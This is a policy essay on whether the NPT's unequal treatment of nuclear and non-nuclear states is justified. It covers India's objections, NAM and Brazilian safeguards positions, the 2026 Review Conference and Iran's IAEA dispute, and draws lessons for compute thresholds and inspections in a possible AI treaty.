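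The public arguments can still be sound even if a government has selfish reasons for making them. But those reasons matter to anyone negotiating with that government. Stronger disarmament terms would probably not have won India's signature in 1968, and compensation might not have either. Trivedi had told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in 1967 that "nobody wants any compensation". A state that complains of discrimination may be saying what it would need in order to join, or it may be giving a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds. One way to find out is to offer the equal rule and see whether the state accepts it.

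Something like this has since happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021 and bans nuclear weapons for all its members alike. India took no part in the negotiations and does not consider itself bound. In *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee*, a set of explanations of India's votes, its Permanent Mission to the UN instead favors step-by-step disarmament under a universal and non-discriminatory framework. India can fairly answer that China and Pakistan have not joined the ban either, so joining would disarm India alone. Equal rules don't give a state equal security if its rivals stay out, but that is an objection to the treaty's coverage, not to the status it gives India.

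### Did the other states consent?

The easiest defense of the NPT's two classes of states is that states agreed to them. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Nearly every state has since joined. India was free to refuse and did, so Singh could write that its 1998 tests broke no treaty obligation.

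However, consent shows that a rule is binding, not that it is fair. Someone who accepts a badly paid job because no other is available has a valid contract but may still have a grievance. The two superpowers and their allies had negotiated over the NPT among themselves for about a year before the non-aligned delegations in Geneva saw the full draft. Romania's delegate said he hoped the committee would not be told "take it or leave it". The superpowers did make some concessions, and Husain counted four changes in their draft of January 1968, practically all about disarmament. But they never opened the division of states into two classes to negotiation.

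Consent also cannot justify unequal rules to a state that refused to give it. Singh further objected that the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests could enter into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it. He called this coercion of a country that had refused to sign. The charge seems overstated, because the clause imposed no legal duty on India and allowed it to keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone. The clause did expose India to blame, which is real pressure but much milder than an obligation.

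### Was the inequality meant to end?

A better defense is that the inequality was supposed to be temporary. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the bomb immediately, and in return the nuclear-weapon states would negotiate to give up theirs. On this view, Article IX.3 describes the starting point for disarmament rather than a permanent ranking of states.

The drafting history only partially supports this. The joint draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament, just hopes in the preamble. Trivedi would have preferred a specific program but recognized that the nuclear powers would not accept one, so he asked for an article affirming their "solemn resolve" to disarm. Mexico proposed its own text, and Canada's delegate reminded the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the Mexicans were also well aware of the limits on what the nuclear powers could undertake in the treaty. The final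 Article VI had no timetable, so it was close to what Trivedi had asked for. India nevertheless dismissed it in 1968 as "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it".

States without nuclear weapons had no sanction to use, but the treaty had an expiry date. Article X required the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty entered into force and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let states without weapons ask for evidence of disarmament at each renewal. In May 1995 the parties chose indefinite extension. Singh said this made nuclear weapons legitimate forever, and he thought it was irreversible because amendments could be vetoed.

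That reading goes too far in law. Article VI survived the extension unchanged, and the 1995 conference reaffirmed the importance of fulfilling it. The next year, the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, addressed it in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of the answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament. The court interpreted Article VI as an obligation to achieve a precise result, not merely to behave in a certain way. Under that interpretation, a state that negotiates forever without disarming has not met its obligation.

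The opinion supports the claim that the inequality is legally supposed to end, but it is much weaker evidence that the inequality will end. The opinion was advisory, set no deadline and found no state in breach. The Court also noted that the duty fell on all 182 states then party to the treaty, which lets each nuclear-weapon state say that it is waiting for others. The nuclear powers saw no need to change course after the ruling, though accounts of their reaction differ. Singh wrote that they had all decried it, whereas Ware, in *The World Court and Nuclear Weapons*, reports that they declared their policies already consistent with it.

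Since then, the United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they held at the height of the Cold War, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal or accepted a date for doing so. The conferences that review the treaty every five years have little power to press them. In 2026, the parties failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, most recently Iran, so anger about disarmament does not explain all three failures. Still, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, counts disarmament among the disputes that remain open.

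States that lost patience with Article VI of the NPT turned to the ban treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces that treaty to the court's 1996 opinion, which confirmed that no universal prohibition existed and that states had a duty to negotiate disarmament. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's members held their first review conference in late 2026 and, unlike the NPT's members, agreed on a text. No nuclear-weapon state has joined the ban treaty, which made agreement easier.

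The temporary-inequality defense accurately describes the bargain but not what followed. The states without nuclear weapons fulfilled their side immediately and under inspection. In 1995 they gave up their best means of holding the nuclear-armed states to their promise, and a year later they received a favorable court opinion.

### Does the inequality make everyone safer?

The strongest defense of the unequal rules is that states without the bomb gain from them even if the five nuclear-weapon states break their word. A state without the bomb usually worries most about its neighbors. If two rivals would each build a bomb only for fear that the other will, both gain from a treaty in which each agrees not to build one and inspectors check. In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s, and today there are nine. By a crude count, each new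 nuclear-armed state adds more possible nuclear wars than the one before. Five such states form 10 pairs that could fight one (5 × 4 ÷ 2), nine form 36, and 25 would form 300, though most of these pairs have no quarrel.

The behavior of states without weapons fits this argument. More than 20 Latin American countries signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 regional ban on nuclear weapons that preceded the NPT by a year. Every state in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined (Anduiza, 2026, *Latin America's Long Game*). Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the NPT's indefinite extension partly to the view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Graham led the American effort at the 1995 conference and had an interest in describing the outcome that way, but the motive is plausible for governments with nervous neighbors.

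India's own tests are further evidence. Pakistan held its own tests within three weeks, a response Singh himself called predictable. India then had an openly nuclear-armed rival on its western border, as well as China to the north. According to Himal, the nuclear threat to India had been lower just before the tests than a decade earlier.

The best objection is that "everyone" includes some states that the treaty leaves exposed. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. The NPT would have forbidden India to build its own bomb while placing no limit on China's arsenal. The nuclear powers offered assurances only to states that joined the treaty, and the promised help would come through the Security Council, where a veto could block it. Trivedi had warned in 1967, before this offer, that assurances are not the same as security. Japan and West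 Germany could rely on alliances with the United States, but non-aligned India had no equivalent. It is far from obvious that joining would have made a state in India's position safer, even if it would have made the world as a whole safer.

Showing that the NPT is better than no treaty does not show that its terms were necessary. Trivedi's alternative would have stopped all further production of nuclear weapons by any state. It was also unequal, because the nuclear powers would have kept their existing stocks, but it would have prevented new nuclear states just as well as the NPT. The counting argument supports his version at least as strongly, since it would have limited both the number of weapons and the number of states that had them. The usual answer was that the nuclear powers would never agree. Trivedi thought it no more realistic to expect non-nuclear states to welcome a treaty that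 made them less secure. Most of them did join the NPT, but India did not.

### A test for unequal rules

These arguments suggest three questions to ask of any treaty that treats states differently:

- Is the distinction tied to risk, or only to who got there first?
- Is it open to change, either because states can move between categories or because the privilege ends on a known condition?
- Can the favored states justify it to the others with reasons they would accept if the positions were reversed?

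The NPT's cut-off date does poorly on the first question because it sorts states by when they exploded a nuclear device, which is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Trivedi argued that, if anything, the powerful and well-armed deserve more suspicion than the unarmed. A defender can reply that the date tracks risk indirectly, because each additional nuclear state adds danger and nobody could force the existing ones to disarm. That reply explains why the negotiators drew the line where they did, but it doesn't justify keeping the line in place.

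The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status avoids rewarding states for testing, as the treaty would if any state could gain that status by exploding a bomb. A good rule for a dangerous technology should therefore reduce the inequality by shrinking the privilege, not by extending it to more states. Article VI was meant to do this, but it has no deadline, and the nuclear-weapon states can veto amendments. The rule can be justified to a non-nuclear state as a temporary measure, but it becomes harder to justify with each decade it stays in place.

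A compute threshold looks much fairer. It applies to any training run above a given size, whoever carries it out, and doesn't single out countries by name or history. Compute is also a rough measure of risk. If the threshold triggers inspections, most of the early ones would be in frontier states, whereas NPT inspections fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons.

A threshold can have the same effect as a cut-off date. Suppose a treaty bans all new training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. One country already has a model that took 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and another has never gone beyond 10<sup>25</sup>. Both must obey the same limit, but the first keeps a model trained with more compute than the second is allowed to use. If the limit stays fixed and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, the second country could match that model with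 a permitted run after a little over two years, because 2<sup>2.3</sup> is about 5.

It would also let everyone reach that level, including the reckless, so the treaty's managers would have good reason to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If they halved it every year, the second country would never catch up. A threshold that follows risk more closely therefore preserves the leader's advantage more firmly, unless the rule also covers existing models. A compute-poor state's fairest objection would be to this advantage, and the frontier states could not answer it by pointing out that the limit is the same for everyone.

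Frontier states could answer the discrimination objection by also accepting limits on their existing models, for instance on running them at large scale or using them to develop stronger ones. The procedure for changing the threshold would also matter. If frontier states alone could revise it, they would have the same control over the rule that Article VIII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states over theirs. States with little compute would need a real vote on revisions and enough access to the technical evidence to judge whether a proposed change reflects the danger or only protects the leading states.

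## Non-aligned states' objections to wider nuclear safeguards

India stayed out of the NPT, but most other non-aligned countries joined it and opened their declared nuclear material to inspectors. Since then they have mainly argued about what the IAEA may add to those inspections. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a group of about 120 mostly developing states that dates from the Cold War, takes common positions on the treaty and at the IAEA. Its own papers suggest that it supports the inspections its members agreed to and resists making anything further compulsory, though Western critics sometimes describe it as an obstacle to verification.

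### What the group accepts and rejects

The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT set out its views on inspections about a year before each of the treaty's review conferences. *Safeguards* (2014), *Safeguards* (2019) and *Safeguards* (2025) preceded the conferences planned for 2015, 2020 (held in 2022) and 2026.

All three papers support comprehensive safeguards agreements for every non-nuclear-weapon state and urge states without one to conclude one. The group wants states outside the NPT to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and open all their facilities to inspection. It recognizes the IAEA as the only body competent to verify that states meet their safeguards obligations, which leaves individual governments no role in judging compliance.

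The group mainly objects to measures that go beyond these agreements. It distinguishes legal obligations from voluntary steps that a state takes to build confidence, and insists that voluntary steps must never become obligations. Suppose a government lets inspectors into a workshop that its agreement doesn't cover, to end rumors. If the IAEA then treated such visits as normal, the government would have to keep allowing them, and other governments would learn not to offer similar access. The group therefore warns the agency against acts that exceed its legal powers.

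The group also demands that suppliers not restrict nuclear exports to any NPT member that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It relies on a part of Article III that requires safeguards to avoid hampering a state's economic or technological development. On this reading, a state with such an agreement has already met the safeguards requirement for buying a reactor, so a supplier should not refuse to sell it one until it also signs an Additional Protocol.

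The group also wants more inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states. All three papers call on them to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear activities. These would check that the five do not help others get weapons and would provide a baseline for measuring disarmament. *Verification* (2025), a companion paper by the group, proposes a standing committee to monitor disarmament and calls for the five to declare all their weapons-grade material to the IAEA. These demands would make the burdens less unequal by raising them for the five, without lowering them for anyone else.

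### Changes between 2014 and 2025

Most of the wording stayed the same over eleven years, so the few changes are informative.

| Subject | 2014 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional safeguards measures | Must not "affect" the rights of non-nuclear-weapon states | Same | Must not "undermine, condition or in any way negatively affect" those rights |
| Link to disarmament | No demand that the two advance together | Non-proliferation and disarmament must proceed in parallel | Same, and surplus weapons material should go permanently under international verification |
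| Planning inspections for a whole state | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Requires close consultation, and the state's agreement on practical arrangements |
| IAEA reports | Factual and technically based | Same | Also "professional" |
| IAEA technical cooperation | Rejects its use for political ends | Sentence dropped | Sentence dropped |

The important new word in the first row is "condition". Read literally, the old wording was broader because it ruled out any effect on rights, good or bad. The new wording is aimed more precisely at governments and suppliers that make access to peaceful technology depend on additional inspections.

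The group added its demand for parallel disarmament after the 2015 conference had failed and the treaty banning nuclear weapons had been adopted, but it gave no reason for the addition. It does not say that its members will stop admitting inspectors if disarmament stalls, and they have not done so. In practice, members use the lack of disarmament as a reason to refuse new duties.

At the 2026 conference, Indonesia presented the Non-Aligned Movement's position in *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). The statement described comprehensive safeguards agreements as "the universal standard for verification", a phrase that none of the three earlier papers used. Many Western governments consider the standard to be a comprehensive agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. A state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol therefore meets the Movement's standard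 but not theirs.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

Between about 2012 and 2014, NAM's suspicion of additions to safeguards focused on changes in how the IAEA plans inspections. The older method planned them facility by facility, using rules that were the same in every country and easy to check. Eight kilograms of plutonium counted as enough for a bomb, and inspectors visited any plant that held that much in separated form about once a month. But these rules sent inspectors mainly to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, whether or not anything there looked suspicious.

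Under the state-level concept, the IAEA now directs more effort at the quickest routes to weapons material. Analysts list the plausible routes for a state as a whole, such as diverting fuel, building a secret enrichment plant or importing material. They then decide what inspectors must be able to detect along each route and choose measures to detect it. For example, two countries might have identical stores of low-enriched uranium, but only one might have an enrichment plant. Inspectors using the old method would treat the stores alike, whereas they would now watch the store in the country with the plant more closely, because the plant makes the route from that uranium to a bomb much shorter.

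The IAEA had already planned safeguards this way for states that had an Additional Protocol and a clean record. The dispute began when it prepared to extend the method to all states. Russia led the criticism, and Argentina, Brazil and Iran shared many of its concerns. Because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state, the dispute was not simply between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

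Critics feared, first, that the planning would rest on subjective judgments. The IAEA intended to consider "state-specific factors", which early descriptions did not clearly define. If these included a government's foreign policy or reputation, two countries with the same reactors could get different inspections because the great powers trusted one and disliked the other. One factor kept in the final list, the nature of a state's cooperation with the IAEA, is still open to this complaint, because a government that insists on its exact legal rights might be judged uncooperative.

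The second fear was that foreign intelligence would shape the results. The IAEA's statute invites members to pass on any information they think helpful, but only a few governments have spy satellites and large intelligence services. In March 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that documents it had obtained from the United States, describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, were not authentic. Both critics and defenders of using such intelligence could cite this case, because a government had supplied false evidence and the agency had caught it. Other intelligence has proved valuable. American information about a building in the Syrian desert, which Israel had bombed in 2007, led to an IAEA investigation, which concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor.

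There was also a legal worry that the IAEA might use the new method to get access that only an Additional Protocol provides, even from states without one. Some governments were annoyed that the agency's staff had developed the idea without asking the Board of Governors for approval.

The General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, asked for an explanation in 2012. The Director General's first report, in August 2013, left many governments dissatisfied, and after a series of consultations he issued a much longer one in August 2014. The Board took note of it the following month without formally approving the concept, and the General Conference welcomed the assurances that came with it:

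- The concept creates no new rights or obligations, for states or for the IAEA.
- It applies to every state, but only within that state's own safeguards agreement.
- It does not replace the Additional Protocol or provide another way to obtain the access the protocol gives.
- The IAEA must consult the state closely when developing and carrying out its approach.

The report also limited the state-specific factors to six: the state's legal agreements and the conclusions drawn so far, its nuclear industry, its accounting system, the measures the IAEA can use there, the state's cooperation, and the IAEA's past experience with it. The IAEA kept its right to use information from other governments, provided that it was relevant to safeguards and analysts checked its reliability.

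The IAEA kept its method, and its critics got written limits on it, mostly covering what happens inside the country. In 2025 the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT quoted a 2018 General Conference resolution under which new measures in the field need the state's agreement on practical arrangements. States have no comparable control over how analysts in Vienna rank the routes to a bomb. Governments worried about biased analysis received only an explanation and a promise of consultation.

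AI inspections would probably face a similar choice. A fixed rule, such as one visit a month to every data center above a certain size, is easy to defend as equal treatment but wastes effort on harmless sites. Planning visits by risk sends inspectors where they are needed, but it requires governments to trust someone else's judgment of them.

### Brazil's covered centrifuges

Brazil, which has a nuclear industry, raises objections that closely resemble those of the Non-Aligned Movement. It is an observer in the movement, not a member, so its policies are not evidence of what members do.

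In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a plant at Resende that would enrich uranium for power reactors, using centrifuges its navy had developed. Visiting IAEA inspectors found panels hiding the centrifuges. Brazil said it was protecting an original design from industrial espionage, but some foreign analysts suspected that it wanted to hide the origin of the technology.

Inspectors can do much of their work at such a plant without seeing a centrifuge. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium go in, of which 0.711 percent is uranium-235. The plant makes reactor fuel at 4 percent and leaves waste at 0.3 percent. Since no uranium disappears, the product must weigh about 111 kilograms (1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3)) and the waste about 889. Inspectors can weigh and sample what enters and leaves and compare the results with these figures.

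The calculation fails if the operator also processes undeclared uranium, which could enter and leave between visits while the books for the declared material still balanced. Inspectors therefore want to know how much the plant could produce at full capacity, which depends on how many centrifuges it has and how well they work. They also want to see the pipes, because reconnecting the centrifuges differently can raise the enrichment toward weapons grade.

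By the end of 2004, Brazil and the inspectors had reached a compromise that gave each side most of what it needed. The centrifuges would stay largely out of sight, which kept Brazil's design secret. Inspectors could continue to measure the uranium and would get a better view of the pipes and valves around the centrifuges, so they could check the flows and look for suspicious changes in the piping.

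Countries that owned centrifuge technology, including the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, negotiated limits on access to their centrifuge halls in the early 1980s, before Brazil did. Inspectors could enter at short notice, but only a limited number of times. Brazil's panels blocked more of the view than those rules had, but rich countries had already persuaded the IAEA to respect the same concern for secrecy. It would be hard to call that secrecy legitimate in Europe and suspicious in Brazil without a further reason.

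### An inspectorate shared with Argentina

Brazil usually answers calls for more inspection by saying that it already has a second inspectorate in addition to the IAEA, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazil and Argentina had both run secret enrichment programs under military rule, and neither was in the NPT. Their civilian presidents began exchanging visits to nuclear sites in the 1980s, and the two countries created ABACC in 1991.

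ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. In 1991, the two countries also signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards. The two agencies coordinate their work and share some equipment, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, when the system was already running.

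ABACC avoids much of the discrimination complaint because Argentina and Brazil inspect each other on the same terms. It also gives each country experts who know the other's nuclear industry well. These advantages depend on the two countries having comparable programs and a shared interest in reassurance. A state with one research reactor would gain little from a similar arrangement with a nuclear superpower.

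ABACC's inspectors apply a common system to nuclear material, but the arrangement does not replace an Additional Protocol because it gives the IAEA no right to take samples at places a state has never declared. As of June 2025, neither Brazil nor Argentina had a protocol in force, so the IAEA could vouch only for the material they had declared.

Nuclear suppliers have accepted ABACC, the regional safeguards system Brazil and Argentina share, as a partial substitute for an Additional Protocol. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, decided that a buyer of enrichment technology should have an Additional Protocol or, until it does, a regional system like ABACC. The exception fitted hardly any countries besides Brazil and Argentina. Both were members of the group, and their case shows that states with enough influence may get exceptions to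 a rule that looks uniform.

Brazil has also linked its refusal of the protocol to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states. Its 2008 national defense strategy ruled out any addition to the NPT that widens the treaty's restrictions until those states make progress on disarming. This made NAM's parallel-progress argument national policy. As with India's public case in 1968, it may not be the whole explanation. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and wider access could expose naval work unrelated to nuclear weapons. Its constitution allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes, and the NPT does not forbid submarine reactors.

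The submarine is a harder problem for inspectors than the covered centrifuges. Comprehensive safeguards agreements allow a state to arrange with the IAEA to take nuclear material out of normal inspection while it fuels a military vessel. If inspectors cannot follow the fuel on board, they need other ways to confirm that nobody has diverted it. UNODA lists a working paper on this subject that Brazil submitted in March 2026, and another by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States on Australia's planned submarines.

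In the dispute over Resende, Brazil had a specific secret to protect, and inspectors found another way to get most of what they needed. Changing inspection procedures cannot resolve Brazil's objection to the Additional Protocol, because Brazil has made its consent depend on the conduct of five other governments, which neither it nor the IAEA controls.

### How many members have signed up

At least 71 of NAM's roughly 120 members, or about three in five, had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025. Few would have one if NAM as a bloc prevented better verification. The minimum of 71 is calculated from IAEA totals, which list 47 states with a safeguards agreement but no protocol. At most 44 of these are NAM members, since Argentina, Brazil and Israel are not. Subtracting those 44, and another five for members with no working safeguards agreement, such as Somalia and North Korea, leaves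 71 (120 − 44 − 5). The true number is probably slightly higher, because a few small Pacific states outside NAM also lack a protocol.

Indonesia, which spoke for NAM in 2026, has had an Additional Protocol since 1999. South Africa, Nigeria, Cuba, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates also have one. The total includes India, whose protocol is much weaker than the standard text. Some members also belong to a group that has long called for every state to conclude a protocol, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. Its *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) came from twelve countries, including four NAM members (Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates). South Africa has also chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose restrictions NAM regularly criticizes.

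The same figures also show that NAM members lag behind other states in adopting protocols. Nearly every state outside the movement that has a safeguards agreement also has a protocol, so most of the states without one are NAM members. Several of these are small Caribbean or African countries with almost no nuclear material. A protocol would bring them paperwork and new legislation for little benefit, so the lack of one is weak evidence that they object on principle. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Iran matter far more to inspectors because they have nuclear facilities or ambitions, or a history of disputes with the IAEA.

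A state can have an additional protocol and still sincerely support NAM's position that each state should decide for itself whether to accept one. But such a state gives up almost nothing by defending the freedom to refuse, which matters a great deal to the few states that want to use it. The common position therefore protects a minority of members from pressure and doesn't reflect what most members do. For the same reason, a bloc's statement is a poor guide to how many of its members would join an AI treaty, though a better guide to the wording they would defend together.

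### Safeguards at the 2026 Review Conference

The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, tested how much of that wording other states would accept. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft of a final document early on. The United Nations' *Main Committee II* (2026), an automatic transcript, records how delegations tried to change the safeguards passages.

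Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, supported IAEA safeguards and called the draft a reasonable basis for talks, but wanted clearer wording that concluding an Additional Protocol is a voluntary, sovereign decision. It also proposed a new paragraph about inspections in nuclear-weapon states, so that the section would not focus only on states without nuclear weapons. Egypt has no Additional Protocol, but Arab Group members Jordan, Kuwait, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates each have one.

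Brazil went further, asking to add the word "voluntary" to a paragraph that already called the protocol a sovereign decision, and to delete a passage about the limited assurance that a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives by itself. It also wanted to remove the next paragraph, which, judging by the Arab Group's comments, encouraged states to conclude protocols. The deletion about limited assurance is the hardest to defend. Whether states should have to sign a protocol is a political question, but the IAEA can give less assurance about undeclared activity where it has fewer powers to look for it.

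Brazil also defended a compromise paragraph, probably about submarine fuel, and said it had a stake in it. It refused any process that would cast doubt on the IAEA's dialogue with the state concerned. Denmark asked for references to the IAEA's and the Security Council's decisions on Iran. It also asked to remove language against undue restraints on nuclear trade because it considered the wording too vague.

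None of these amendments took effect, because the conference adopted no final document and made no new decision on safeguards. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Viet produced four versions of the draft and, after concluding that the parties could not agree, did not put the last one up for decision. By then, a single paragraph had replaced the earlier, extensive language on Iran's breaches. That paragraph, quoted in full in Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), expressed serious concern about unresolved non-compliance with safeguards agreements, called for a prompt return to compliance, and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

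The draft's closing passage on Iran was the immediate obstacle. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities, a condemnation many non-Western delegations had also wanted. The voluntary status of the Additional Protocol does not appear in these accounts as a cause of the collapse. Iran is a NAM member, and NAM had nominated it as one of the conference's vice-presidents, but its dispute with the United States was not a refusal of inspections by the bloc.

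The nuclear-weapon states also offered little of the disarmament that NAM wants alongside non-proliferation. The Arms Control Association reports that the five jointly removed specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. The last draft omitted the principle, included in earlier versions, that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, adds that a requirement for "equal" transparency by nuclear-weapon states was also dropped. Rauf, who once headed verification and security policy at the IAEA, regards the dispute over Iran as the trigger for the failure and the nuclear powers' resistance to disarmament as the deeper cause. Elbahtimy agrees that other differences could have prevented agreement on the text, and found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to it.

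The failure changed no state's legal obligations. Non-nuclear-weapon states must still accept comprehensive safeguards. The parties' most recent joint position on the Additional Protocol is still that of the 2010 conference, which agreed that adopting it is each state's sovereign decision. The next review conference is not until 2031.

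## Iran's double-standards argument

Iran's objection to the draft at the 2026 Review Conference is part of a broader argument that its officials also make at the IAEA in Vienna. They say the agency and Western governments hold Iran to rules they excuse others from, and they cite this to explain why inspectors have not returned to most of Iran's nuclear sites. A double standard might justify criticizing the IAEA, delaying an inspection until some danger has passed, or refusing inspections altogether. Refusing inspections requires much stronger reasons than criticizing the agency, but Iranian officials often give the same reasons for both.

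### From the finding to the referral

The IAEA Director General's report of 4 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), covers most of the events up to that month. UN Geneva (2025) gives the vote on the original finding, and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote on the referral.

- 12 June 2025: The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.
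- 13 to 24 June 2025: Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting and, by the end of the month, had decided to withdraw its inspectors.
- 2 July 2025: Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.
- 9 September 2025: Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones.
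- 20 November 2025: The Board demanded precise information about Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war that was still going on in September.
- 10 June 2026: The Board repeated its finding, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions.
- 9 September 2026: The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

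The Board's resolutions show that it made its finding in 2025. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board "finds" that Iran's failures since 2019 amount to non-compliance. A year later, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution with the same title as the Director General's report, it only "recalls" them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's denial of access after the strikes.

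After the referral, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the alleged violations were results of the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That cannot be true of the finding the Board made the day before the bombing began. It is partly true of the June 2026 resolution, in which the Board added a complaint that Iran had given inspectors no access to its previously declared uranium for a year.

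Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board in *Iran Statement at the IAEA Board of Governer* (2026) that the attackers had abused its members' votes to justify killing Iranians. An operation of that size surely took longer to prepare than the one day between the vote and the attack, so the vote can hardly have caused it, and the same resolution endorsed a diplomatic solution. But the vote did give the attackers an official finding to cite.

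Support for the Western resolutions grew from 19 votes to 23, so the attacks did not win Iran more support on the Board, although some of the Board's members changed between the votes. In a speech that the UK government published, the sponsors described the referral as a technical step that the IAEA's Statute requires after any finding of non-compliance. They also said that the Board had repeatedly postponed it to give Iran time. If the Board can postpone a required step for almost 15 months, it has plenty of room for political judgment. The Security Council is unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any measure.

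In November the dispute was no closer to an end. Grossi told the Board that the quarter's only inspections had taken place at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), and the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling".

### The traces and the missing uranium

The 2025 finding was about old sites that Iran had never declared. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles there, and Iran gave no explanation they considered technically credible. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, which were part of an organized program that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it somewhere unknown. Some uranium from experiments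 at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000 is also unaccounted for.

Najafi's main reply is that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even one gram of nuclear material. However, a comprehensive safeguards agreement obliges a state to declare all its nuclear material, so hiding some is a breach wherever it ends up. The Board's statement that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" does not show that Iran diverted material, but it does not clear Iran either.

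Najafi also argues that the Board closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015. It did, but the failures in the 2025 finding date from 2019 onward. Neither the 2015 decision nor Iran's complaints about Israel or the bombing explain the particles that inspectors found later.

The larger worry now is a stockpile that Iran did declare. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and analysts calculated the rest from operating records. At 60 percent, the stockpile contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten if enriched further.

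News reports often say that Iran has this stockpile, but the figure is for the day the attacks began. Some of the uranium may now be under rubble, and some may have been moved. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months.

The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so producing the uranium under inspection did not by itself break the treaty. But Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state to have enriched uranium to 60 percent and stockpiled it. The European Union sees no credible civilian justification for so much of it (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*, 2026). Western governments also hold that Security Council resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching came back into force in September 2025, which Iran, Russia and China dispute.

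### Israel's place outside the treaty

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, although its government does not confirm it. It has never joined the NPT and has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iran has joined the treaty but faces sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, and it has been bombed by Israel and the United States.

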